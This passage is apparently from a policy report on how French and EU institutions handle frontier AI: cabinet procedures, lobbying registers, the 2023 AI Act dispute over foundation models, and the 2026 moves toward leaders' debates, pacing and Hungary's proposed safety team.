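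These differences affect how far evidence from one capital applies to another. In Paris or Brussels, briefing the cabinet means using the main route to a decision, but Stockholm has no exact equivalent.

### Commission cabinets

The Commission requires each commissioner's cabinet to include several nationalities and expects many of the advisers to come from its own staff. Henna Virkkunen's cabinet matters most for routine work on frontier AI. As commissioner for digital policy, she oversees DG Connect, the department that contains the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act. Ursula von der Leyen's cabinet matters when an issue is large or contested, because the president sets the Commission's political guidelines and controls the agenda of its meetings.

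Suppose the AI Office drafts a proposal on reporting AI incidents. The adviser who covers AI in Virkkunen's cabinet discusses it with the drafters and tells them what she could accept. An important initiative also needs early political clearance, which in practice involves the president's cabinet.

DG Connect then opens an inter-service consultation. It always consults the Legal Service, along with the other departments that have an interest in the draft, and they normally have at least ten working days to comment. The trade department might worry about the US government's reaction, and the justice department about personal data in the reports. Officials resolve most of these comments among themselves.

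Any remaining issues go to the cabinets. The advisers who cover the subject for their commissioners meet first. The heads of cabinet then discuss the text at their weekly meeting, usually on a Monday, chaired by the Commission's secretary-general. If the heads of cabinet agree, the College of commissioners normally adopts the text without discussion, typically on the Wednesday. Otherwise, the College debates it. The College can decide by a majority of its members (14 of 27), but it rarely votes.

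The Commission's system is formally more equal than the French one. In Paris an adviser to the prime minister can overrule a minister's representative on the spot, while no commissioner's cabinet can formally overrule another's. But the president controls the College's agenda, and the College cannot vote for a proposal that never reaches it. A group that has persuaded Virkkunen's adviser has the support of the office that starts the file, but von der Leyen's cabinet could still block the proposal because of a doubt, and the group might never find out.

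Léglise-Costa told MPs that the SGAE also coordinates France's "strategy of influence" in the EU institutions, which includes getting French nationals into strategic posts and seconding national experts to Brussels. A government can therefore influence a proposal before the Commission publishes it, through people it knows there, and afterwards as a member of the Council.

### Who gets a meeting, and what the public can find out

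Advisers choose whom to meet, within the rules. Large AI developers have staff whose whole job is to request these meetings. A safety organisation such as France's CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) can request them too, and may well be welcome, since an adviser who covers a dozen subjects has good reason to talk to someone who can explain one of them. How much of this contact becomes public varies greatly by country.

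In France, a 2016 anti-corruption law known as Sapin II created a register of lobbyists, kept by the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP). Companies and associations that lobby regularly must register and file a yearly return listing the subjects they raised, the kind of decision they wanted to influence, the category of official they approached and roughly what they spent. Ministers and their advisers form a single category, and the return need not name the adviser or give the date. A reader may therefore learn that a company contacted the economy minister or his cabinet about AI in a given year, but not whether it did so before or after the ministry changed its position.

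The EU rules are stricter. Since late 2014, commissioners and members of their cabinets have had to publish the date and subject of each meeting with lobbyists, and the organisation's name. They may normally meet only organisations in the EU Transparency Register, which lists lobbyists' clients, budgets and interests. In January 2025 the Commission extended the duty to its managers, down to heads of unit, and required minutes to be published too. These lists make counts such as Corporate Europe Observatory's possible, but they leave out chance conversations at conferences and emailed position papers that never lead to a meeting.

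The *bleus* remain almost entirely closed. French law protects them as part of the secrecy of government deliberations, normally for 25 years. The Secrétariat général du Gouvernement does not usually send them out on request, tells recipients to copy them as little as possible, and can restrict a sensitive one to the Élysée's secretary general and the directors of the cabinets that took part. This makes influence much harder to trace, because the record of who gave way at Matignon would often be the best evidence.

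A claim that a briefing changed the French position on AI therefore needs other evidence, ideally a dated note from before the meeting, a different instruction after it, and an official willing to explain the change.

### Are cabinets good at this?

The best argument for cabinets is that somebody has to decide when ministries disagree. Frontier AI falls under at least half a dozen ministries, each with good reason to see it differently, and letters between them can circulate for weeks. A chair with the prime minister's authority can settle the disagreement in an afternoon. EU negotiations continue even when a government has no position, and Germany's abstentions show the disadvantage of not having one.

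Cabinets also give elected politicians some hold over their ministries. A new minister depends on civil servants who know the subject better and will still be there after the next election. A few loyal advisers can ask why the ministry recommends a particular option and whether officials left out any others. This scrutiny can be worthwhile even to someone who dislikes the secrecy of the French system.

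The first complaint is that cabinets lack expertise, and on AI their staffing supports it. A team of ten covering all of digital policy, including whoever handles the press and the minister's diary, will include few people who can judge a developer's safety tests. This would matter less if the cabinet simply passed on what the administration knows, since France has had a national institute for evaluating AI and its safety since 2025. The problem arises when an adviser has an hour to turn a technical note into a political recommendation. He will rely on whoever supplied the clearest page, which may be a civil servant, a company or a campaign group.

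Overload makes this worse. France held 1,219 interministerial meetings in 2023, about 23 a week, each under an adviser to the prime minister. The official *Rapport sur la coordination du travail interministériel* (Leca and Thabet, 2007) already described the coordination work as racing out of control. The government told the MP Marc Le Fur that the prime minister would now accept only clearly identified and well-prepared disputes, and that the number of meetings had dropped noticeably. It fell from 1,635 in 2006 to 1,055 in 2007, an election year, but rose to 1,419 in 2008. The 2019 circular asked for much the same discipline, yet there were 1,531 meetings in 2021. The drop to 689 in 2024 probably owes more to the dissolution of parliament and a long summer under a caretaker government than to greater discipline among ministries.

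Turnover is the second complaint. The French government whose advisers the budget annex counted took office in December 2024. By 12 October 2025 it had gone, and the *Décret du 12 octobre 2025 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2025) listed the ministers of a new one. Some advisers move from one minister to the next, so ten months can't be taken as the average length of service. Still, an adviser who joined that winter with no background in AI had less than a year to learn the subject and apply it. An account from the École de Paris du management describes the permanent staff at Matignon, who stay on as governments change. They preserve the procedure and the files, but they are lawyers, clerks and secretaries, so their continuity does not help much with AI.

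Short tenures probably also tilt access towards organisations with money. Each new cabinet needs briefing from scratch, and a company with a public affairs team can do this every ten months more easily than a charity with two policy staff. The charity may get more lasting value from the civil servants, who stay, even though a meeting with them looks less impressive in an annual report. (A later section deals with who funds the safety organisations themselves.)

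Opacity is the hardest complaint to rebut. Outsiders struggle to count exemptions from the staffing limits or find out what cabinets cost. Some secrecy is justified, because ministers' representatives would argue less frankly if every concession soon became public, but that reason does not apply to staffing and costs. The former MP René Dosière estimated that the 2025 cabinets cost about €170.7 million a year, a figure he called approximate because many running costs could not be identified, according to HATVP's *Veille juridique* (2026). He also found that nearly half of cabinet members earned more than their minister, and proposed an ethics officer for the government.

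Even the rules that govern ministers' work are partly out of public view. The prime minister's staff regularly compile the relevant laws and circulars, but the government told an MP that it does not publish the compilations as a separate document (a reply on the Assemblée nationale's site). Caron (2025) recalls in *Le Premier ministre en droit gouvernemental* that the former prime minister Michel Rocard, when asked whether a law of government work existed, replied that if it did, its only source would be the prime minister. A prime minister who wanted a clearer public record of how AI files are handled could therefore change a good deal by circular, without waiting for parliament.

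## The 2023 dispute over foundation models in the AI Act

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to take binding rules on foundation models out of the AI Act, about a month before negotiations on the law were due to end. "Foundation model" was then the usual term for a large model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead.

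Two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had been lobbying for lighter rules and had unusually good access to ministers. Because much more of this contact than usual has become public, the dispute is the strongest available test of whether such access changes the law on frontier AI.

### How the talks broke down

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. Software that screens job applicants was high-risk, for example, and a spam filter was not. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme well because one model could do both jobs. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put obligations on the developers of foundation models.

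Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a single text in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Commission also takes part. Spain held the Council presidency and spoke for the 27 governments. Spain and Parliament's team worked on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for "high-impact" models. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a critical account by Jascha Bareis on Verfassungsblog, says these duties included red-teaming before release, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards, and external audits afterwards. On 24 October the negotiators seemed close to a deal on the tiers, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023).

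Early in November, France, Germany and Italy objected in the Council's telecom working party, where national officials prepare the ministers' position. On Friday 10 November, the Spanish negotiators came to a technical meeting on foundation models without a clear mandate, and Parliament's representatives walked out together, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that as he left the room he would have given the law a "maybe 0% or 10%" chance of passing. By the following Wednesday he thought the odds were even.

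The three governments circulated a joint non-paper, an informal document that commits nobody, on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called their position a U-turn. The paper mattered because of the three countries' votes in the Council. They have nearly half of the EU's population, more than enough to block a law, but the treaties also require at least four states to do so, which left them needing one ally. On 21 November, Table.Media judged that the Council would have no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models, while Parliament was rejecting a text without them.

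On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had mentioned that the dispute could be resolved by leaving the matter to a future AI body and later implementing acts, though he did not much like the idea. The Commission then offered a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Outsiders opposed weakening the rules. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as a "historic failure", and Amnesty International criticised the three governments the next day (ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023)).

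The dispute over foundation models had nearly caused the law to fail in November, but it was apparently not the hardest issue in the last trilogue, which opened on 6 December and took 36 hours of negotiation. By 7 December the media were reporting an agreement on foundation models, as a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing noted while the talks were still running. Negotiators were still arguing about police use of AI near the end of the session, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*.

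### What the three governments proposed

The non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), argues that the risks of AI lie in its applications and not in the technology. The three governments therefore wanted the Act to regulate AI systems and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was a model card, a technical description that every developer would have to make available. It would include details such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the intended use, known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer's breaches to this body, which would make suspected violations public. Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly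 failed to correct breaches during an observation period, the EU could set up a sanctions system after an impact assessment.

Bareis asked how a rule can be mandatory if nobody can enforce it. This is a fair objection to the scheme's first few years, but publicity and the threat of later sanctions make it more than the "lofty ethical principles" he saw in it.

The governments also opposed having two tiers of rules, even though stricter rules for the largest models would initially have applied to American companies. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the governments feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the big ones had to meet the rules. That worry is plausible, but the position also suited the American companies, and this later raised suspicions about whose interests it served.

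### Access in Paris and Berlin

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives the fullest account of the lobbying, drawing on research by LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des multinationales in France. All three groups campaign against corporate influence, so the meetings and papers they found deserve more weight than their characterizations of the lobbying.

Mistral started in April 2023. Just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, to discuss generative AI. President Macron also had Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. The quoted post is unusually direct testimony of influence, but it does not mention the AI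 Act, and the announcement may have been about something else, such as funding.

Mistral's best-connected adviser was Cédric O, who had advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019 and was then minister for digital affairs until May 2022. These posts would have taught him how files move between a ministry, a cabinet and the Élysée. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

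He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat alongside Google and Meta on a generative AI committee that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

French senators criticised his conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that after he left office, the transparency authority, HATVP, barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. It also reports that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million, but it does not report any finding by HATVP that he broke these conditions.

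In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing. In August the government invited the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, to its retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers. LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate the applications of models and not the models themselves. Wissing told Reuters much the same, as quoted by DailyAI, saying "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology".

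The company's first entry in the German lobby register, dated 17 August 2023, put the number of people working on lobbying at 51 to 60 (Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023)). This is almost certainly a mistake. For the whole of 2023, the company later declared 0.35 of a full-time post and spending of €30,001 to €40,000 (Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025)). If the later figures are right, the company obtained a dozen meetings at the top of the German government with about a third of one person's time, so ministers probably wanted the meetings at least as much as the company did.

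In October, officials from the three governments met technology industry representatives to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Habeck said afterwards that Europe needed innovation-friendly regulation of AI, "including general purpose AI". Within weeks, the three governments were opposing the Spanish proposal in Brussels.

### The replies, and Microsoft's investment

Cédric O testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory had contrasted his lobbying with a remark he made as a minister in 2022, "we need more regulation". He told the MPs that his positions had not changed at all. He objected to rules based on a model's power rather than its use, and said such rules had entered the text only in September 2023, after he had left government.

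His two positions are compatible. He still wants strict rules for risky uses. He regretted the delay to the rules on high-risk AI for children, although he said those rules do not help his new education business. His dating is only partly convincing, because the tiers may have been new that autumn, but Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models in June.

The companies were fairly content with the result. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis said that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line", which comes close to claiming credit. Chief executives have reasons to make such statements, as the earlier discussion of self-reported influence suggests. Mensch might also have said the same if the law had never much threatened Mistral.

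In February 2024, Microsoft announced that it was investing €15 million in Mistral and would offer the company's models on its Azure cloud service. Microsoft first said it had taken no stake, then clarified that the money would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. Kim van Sparrentak, an MEP who had worked closely on the Act, told Reuters that the law had almost collapsed for the sake of "European champions" and that "European regulators have been played" (Coulter, 2024, *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says*). In the same article, a French finance ministry official replied that France had not known of the partnership during the negotiations, and Mensch said Mistral remained committed to being an independent European company.

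Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. The overlap is awkward for Mistral, which presented itself as Europe's alternative to American technology, but it does not contradict the French official, who spoke only about what the government knew.

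It also does not show that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Participants in the negotiations had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the lobbying for them. But companies can leave the lobbying to another company with the same interest without any agreement between them. Green MEPs asked two commissioners to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front.

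### What the governments asked for and what they got

| Demand in the joint paper | Final AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI systems, not foundation models | Developers of general-purpose models have duties whatever the use | Lost |
| Codes of conduct in place of statutory duties | Statutory duties; companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance | Mostly lost |
| No two-tier approach | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, extra duties for those with systemic risk | Lost |
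| No sanctions at first, and later ones only after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Fines are in the law, but the Commission could not impose them in the first year | Partly won |
| A model card for every model | Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, with exemptions for some open models | Largely won, as a legal duty |
| A body that writes guidelines and checks the cards | The AI Office, which can also demand information and evaluate models | Won, with stronger powers than the three asked for |
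| A clear distinction between models and systems | Separate definitions | Won |
| A role for European standards | Companies will be able to use harmonised standards to show compliance | Won |

The three governments did best on the demands that hardly anyone opposed. They had praised Spain's work on definitions in their paper, and Benifei was already talking about a role for an EU-level AI Office. They lost on statutory duties and tiers, the two points that had stopped the negotiations.

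Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless calls the three governments' front "largely successful". It compares the Act with Parliament's position of June 2023, much of which was lost. Most models have only transparency duties, and Parliament's checks on fundamental rights are gone. However, Parliament had nearly agreed to tiers on 24 October, before the three governments objected, so it had probably already given up some of this. The tiered proposal is the fairer baseline for the November dispute, and the clearest loss from it is the external audit. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but lets them do the testing themselves.

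The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also draw up technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Aleph Alpha's lawyer Sohn (2024) listed a model card among the ways to provide that information, so the model cards proposed in the joint paper still have a practical role.

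The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act requires notification but not authorisation, although Cédric O told the MPs that developers above the threshold need an authorisation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The delay that O regretted applies to high-risk uses, not to these duties.

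According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold in early 2024. But the threshold is fixed, so more models exceed it as training runs grow. The tier was therefore a bigger defeat for the three governments than it seemed at the time.

### Lobbying, industrial policy or legal doubt

The argument that lobbying influenced the governments rests mainly on timing and wording. Aleph Alpha and Mistral had months of contact with the two governments that led the resistance, and those governments then adopted the companies' argument and reversed their positions late in the negotiation. The contact very likely made some difference.

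But the wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because "Regulate uses, not technology" was already the principle of the Commission's 2021 proposal, published two years before Mistral was founded. A German official could have found it there. Italy also signed the joint paper, although Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian company with a role like Mistral's.

Another explanation is that the governments wanted European AI companies anyway. Haziyev's (2025) master's thesis, *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, traces the French position to a centralised state tradition and a long-standing wish for strategic autonomy. It describes Germany as more cautious and more concerned with legal clarity and accountability. This account fits France well but does less to explain why a cautious Germany would oppose binding rules for the most powerful models three weeks before the last scheduled trilogue.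 Its sources are legislation, strategies and public statements, which show how governments justified their positions but not who had persuaded them.

Some evidence suggests that the German government was looking for companies to support before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings began. In April 2023 an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering the technology so widely. If the government was already looking, that would also explain why Aleph Alpha needed so little lobbying staff.

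Once France had a promising model developer in Mistral, any French government would probably have worried about rules that might hurt the company, even if it had never lobbied. Mistral's lobbying could add the claim that these particular rules would hurt it, and ministers had few ways to check that claim in the weeks they had.

Later events have not supported the claim especially well. By January 2025 Mistral was the only European company still plausibly competing with OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). Aleph Alpha had stopped developing frontier models by July 2025, when it planned to sign only the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's code of practice. Mistral also signed the code (Bertuzzi, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, 2025). By May 2026 Mistral had 1,000 employees,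 five of them in compliance. Mensch told the same French inquiry that compliance was tiresome but feasible (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

He still thinks that European rules frighten off new founders and favour big companies. He said American firms have far more lobbyists in Brussels to get rules applied in ways that suit them. Cédric O asked whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act. Neither offered figures, and Mistral's growth is not evidence either way, because the company had already raised several hundred million euros before the law existed.

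The third explanation is that the legal argument was sincere. The Act is built like product-safety law, in which duties depend on a product's purpose, and a foundation model has no particular purpose. O told the MPs, in a comparison he credited to Luc Julia, that nobody regulates hammers but the law forbids hitting people with them. He said a threshold based on training treats a model that studies clouds for the weather service like one that talks to children. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. Bareis made the more practical objection that a flaw in a foundation model spreads to everything built on it, and that rules on uses alone would leave thousands of smaller companies and public agencies to deal with faults they did not cause.

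The doubt was serious, and some officials surely held it sincerely. But it could have been raised as early as 2021, so it does not by itself explain a reversal in November 2023. The joint paper is also inconsistent about it, because a compulsory card that reports a model's size and security tests is a rule about the technology, even if a light one.

The most likely explanation combines all three. The French and German governments already wanted national AI companies and had a respectable legal argument. The companies probably made them more willing to use it, even at the risk of losing the whole law. That would be real influence over two governments' positions and over what the negotiators discussed in November. The effect on the Act itself was much smaller, perhaps the loss of the external audits and some softer wording in the Commission's compromise. Nobody has published the drafts and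 instructions that would show who asked for each of these changes.

Only some of the relevant documents are available. Verheecke's request, *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*, obtained the Commission's records of a meeting with Mistral in March 2024. Any *bleu* that set the French position in November 2023 will normally stay closed to the public until 2048.

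## How frontier AI reached the agenda of EU ministers and leaders

In 2023, European governments argued about frontier AI because they had to agree on a draft law by a deadline. In 2026, EU leaders had no text to adopt, so somebody had to put the subject on their agenda. On 2 July, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face, European Council President António Costa committed to holding a debate. That summer's incidents, and the warnings from AI companies that followed, probably did more to change what leaders and ministers discussed than to get the discussion scheduled.

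### Who controls the agenda

The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency has most of the control over ministers' agendas. It drafts indicative agendas in advance for its six-month term, except those for foreign ministers' meetings, which the EU's diplomatic service prepares. Cyprus did this for the first half of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft agendas for Council meetings during the first semester of 2026* (2025), and Ireland held the presidency for the second half.

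Draft texts on AI go first to the telecom working party, which passes whatever it cannot settle to the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper), made up of the member states' ambassadors or their deputies. If Coreper agrees on a text, ministers normally approve it without discussion. Coreper also looks at each ministerial agenda but apparently changes little. Before an agriculture meeting in November 2025, for example, it simply took note of the main items "as presented by the Presidency", according to a Council of the EU record.

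Any government, or the Commission, can ask for an agenda item, normally at least 16 days before the meeting. The easiest option is "any other business", which lets a minister inform colleagues of something without anyone having to make a decision. France asked for such an item at a competitiveness meeting in December 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026). A government that wants a full debate on frontier AI, with a background paper and questions for ministers to answer, needs the presidency to agree.

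Costa drafts the agenda for leaders' summits. The rules require him to do so in close cooperation with the Commission president and the leader of the country that holds the rotating presidency. He submits the draft to the General Affairs Council, where ministers, usually those for European affairs, prepare the summits. Delegations got the draft for the summit of 18 December 2025 on 10 November, more than five weeks ahead, according to the Council of the EU's *European Council meeting (18 and 19 December 2025)* (2025).

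Costa has more freedom with an informal meeting, because it adopts no conclusions for ministers and ambassadors to negotiate beforehand. The Irish prime minister's department organised the Dublin meeting, and Costa chaired it. The informal format was meant to support "open political discussion and strategic reflection", according to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*.

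This format suits Costa. According to The Irish Times' *Thorny issues remain on EU leaders’ table* (2025), he prefers open-ended strategic discussions to squabbles over communiqué wording and has limited summits to a single day. The same article criticises this approach for leaving difficult issues unresolved. An informal meeting could therefore put AI in front of 27 leaders quickly but was unlikely to produce a decision.

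### The Expert Forum

The Commission began seeking outside advice on frontier AI months before Costa acted. Its AI Office invited senior people to apply by 12 March to join an Expert Forum. The call listed European AI developers, investors and industrial companies first, then "other frontier AI experts" (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*).

More than 100 experts took part in the first meeting in April. Agenda Digitale (2026) reports that nine European AI developers attended, including Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs, along with about 50 technical researchers, about 40 people from companies and investors, and about 20 from think tanks and universities. Large developers from outside Europe and officials from the member states and the Commission also attended.

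The AI Office published the experts' findings on 15 July under the heading "competitiveness, sovereignty and security". Its summary is almost entirely about how Europe can build frontier models or secure access to those built by others. The experts thought the next one or two years could be decisive. They called computing infrastructure and the energy to power it the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also asked for more capital for growing companies and clearer law on training data (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, 2026).

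The EU produces about 15% of the world's economic output but hosts an estimated 5% of the world's AI computing power, and European frontier developers earn about 1% as much revenue as their foreign competitors. The experts suggested raising the EU's share of computing power to 15%. Global capacity doubles roughly every seven months, so Europe would have to expand at that pace just to keep its current share.

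According to Agenda Digitale, the report describes two trends that worried the experts. Leading developers use their best models to automate research on the next generation, which several experts saw as a step towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successor without people. Companies also use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so public authorities don't fully know what frontier AI can do. As evidence that AI's cyber capabilities are improving fast, the report cites a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in a security-hardened operating system.

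The experts also recommended making frontier AI a political priority. The Commission says the report does not reflect its official position, and the AI Office has promised only to rank the recommendations and work with others on them. Since August the AI Office has also had to enforce the AI Act against developers, including some that took part in the forum. It will have to show that its desire for European models doesn't make it supervise them less strictly.

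### Costa's decision in July

In late June, dozens of members of the European Parliament, led by Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the Green group, asked Costa to call a special summit on AI as soon as possible. They called AI the most important structural transformation of our time and wanted leaders to discuss innovation, safety and ethics together, according to Infocom, citing Politico.

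On 2 July, Costa met the French economist Philippe Aghion, and afterwards wrote that he would propose a debate on AI at one of the European Council's next meetings. He said AI development had to be ethical and respect digital sovereignty and Europe's social model. His office later told Politico that the debate could be held on 15 October, 13 November or 17 December. Politico reported the plan on 21 July, according to Stratfor's *EU* (2026).

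Contrary to one popular explanation, the Hugging Face attack cannot have prompted Costa's promise, because he made the promise first. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Costa also made the promise before the AI Office published the Expert Forum's findings, although he may have heard of them earlier, since he prepares his agendas with the Commission president.

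The MEPs' letter came only days before Costa's announcement, so it may have influenced him. But the MEPs wanted a special summit, and they got only part of a day at an already scheduled meeting more than four months later. The conversation with Aghion was even closer to the announcement, but Costa may have used the occasion to announce something his staff had been planning for weeks.

A US government decision may have mattered more than either. In June, the government cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, raising alarm in Europe about its dependence on American technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). This would explain why Costa wrote about digital sovereignty, but EU officials had used the word "sovereignty" often for years, so his wording is weak evidence of what prompted him.

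Alternatively, Costa may simply have waited for space on the agenda, because wars, including the one in Iran, had left leaders little time for other subjects in the first half of 2026. The cut-off and the letter would then explain why he gave that space to AI rather than to something else. That seems to me the most the timing can support.

In mid-July, Costa met a group of European experts and professionals that included Audrey Herblin-Stoop, a leading lobbyist for Mistral. He said afterwards that the EU must strengthen its digital sovereignty, make investment easier and promote lifelong learning, while protecting minors and European values. Mistral had access to him while he was deciding what the debate should cover. The meeting cannot have caused the debate, because it came after his promise, and he had already spoken of sovereignty two weeks earlier.

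### Leaders who wanted the AI Act delayed

Some of the leaders Costa invited had already spoken out on AI, mostly to ask for less regulation. In June 2025 Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause in a central part of the AI Act. Belgium's Bart De Wever criticised European over-regulation of AI. In April 2026 German chancellor Friedrich Merz sought an exemption for industrial uses of AI, Infocom reports.

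Merz made his demand during negotiations on a simplification package called Omnibus VII. One of its two proposed regulations would simplify how the AI Act's rules take effect. When the Council agreed its position, the presidency argued that "streamlining the AI rules is essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty" (EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the statement). Sovereignty was thus an argument for postponing rules as well as for building data centres.

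The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Its main effect is to delay the start of duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

Kristersson asked for a pause, and one came 13 months later. He was only partly responsible, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, which would have made a delay tempting even without him. Still, several heads of government wanted a pause, and their ministers had enough votes in the Council to approve it.

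The package left the duties of frontier developers in place, and the Commission's power to fine them took effect six days after the law entered into force. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. By August 2026 the EU had done nearly the opposite, since it could enforce its rules on the most capable models but had postponed those on high-risk uses.

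### Pacing, and Hungary's safety team

In her State of the Union address on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

Four days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Von der Leyen gives her speech every September, so the essay did not affect its date, but it very likely influenced her choice of theme. Her Commission had spent much of the year trying to speed up European AI, and it is hard to see why she would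 have talked about pacing that week if the head of a leading developer had not just done so.

Hungary went further in October, when it circulated a non-paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to the Hungarian news site 444, the experts would work alongside developers to assess a model's risks while it was still being built and tested, and could slow or stop its development if they judged it too dangerous. Hungary also proposed making independent evaluators compulsory at frontier companies (Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*).

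Hungary's proposal addresses the gap the Expert Forum had found, since outsiders would see models before the developer used them internally. But nearly all of those developers are in the United States or China. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but a European expert who wants to halt a training run in California needs the company's consent or a credible threat to exclude it from the European market. Embedded evaluators also appear in Amodei's September essay, and Hungary may have taken the idea from him, but a power to stop development goes well beyond what he had offered.

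In November, Finland and Estonia followed with a letter on serious AI incidents, Politico reported. Finland, Estonia and Hungary have no frontier developer of their own, so strict rules would be less of a burden for them than for France.

Two groups of experts outside the ministries also tried to influence the debate. One wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* between May and September 2026, without money or instructions from any company, government or EU institution. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto. The strategy has one part for senior policymakers and another, with implementation details, for policy staff in governments and the EU institutions. Including the second part was sensible because cabinet advisers are overworked.

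Its central argument is that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI. It covers both building European models and securing access to foreign ones, but concentrates on the second because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. It may have influenced individual advisers, but it probably did not shape the leaders' discussion in Dublin. Published accounts of that meeting emphasise European models, infrastructure and less dependence on foreign suppliers, rather than guaranteed access to American models.

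The second group was the Commission's own advisers. On 16 November, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They recommended letting lower-risk uses proceed faster but demanded stronger testing and human oversight for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents. They also opposed any weakening of existing law, parts of which the simplification package had just postponed.

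The statement came three days after the leaders had met in Dublin, but it could still inform the ministers in December or the leaders' next discussion in February.

### Dublin, 13 November

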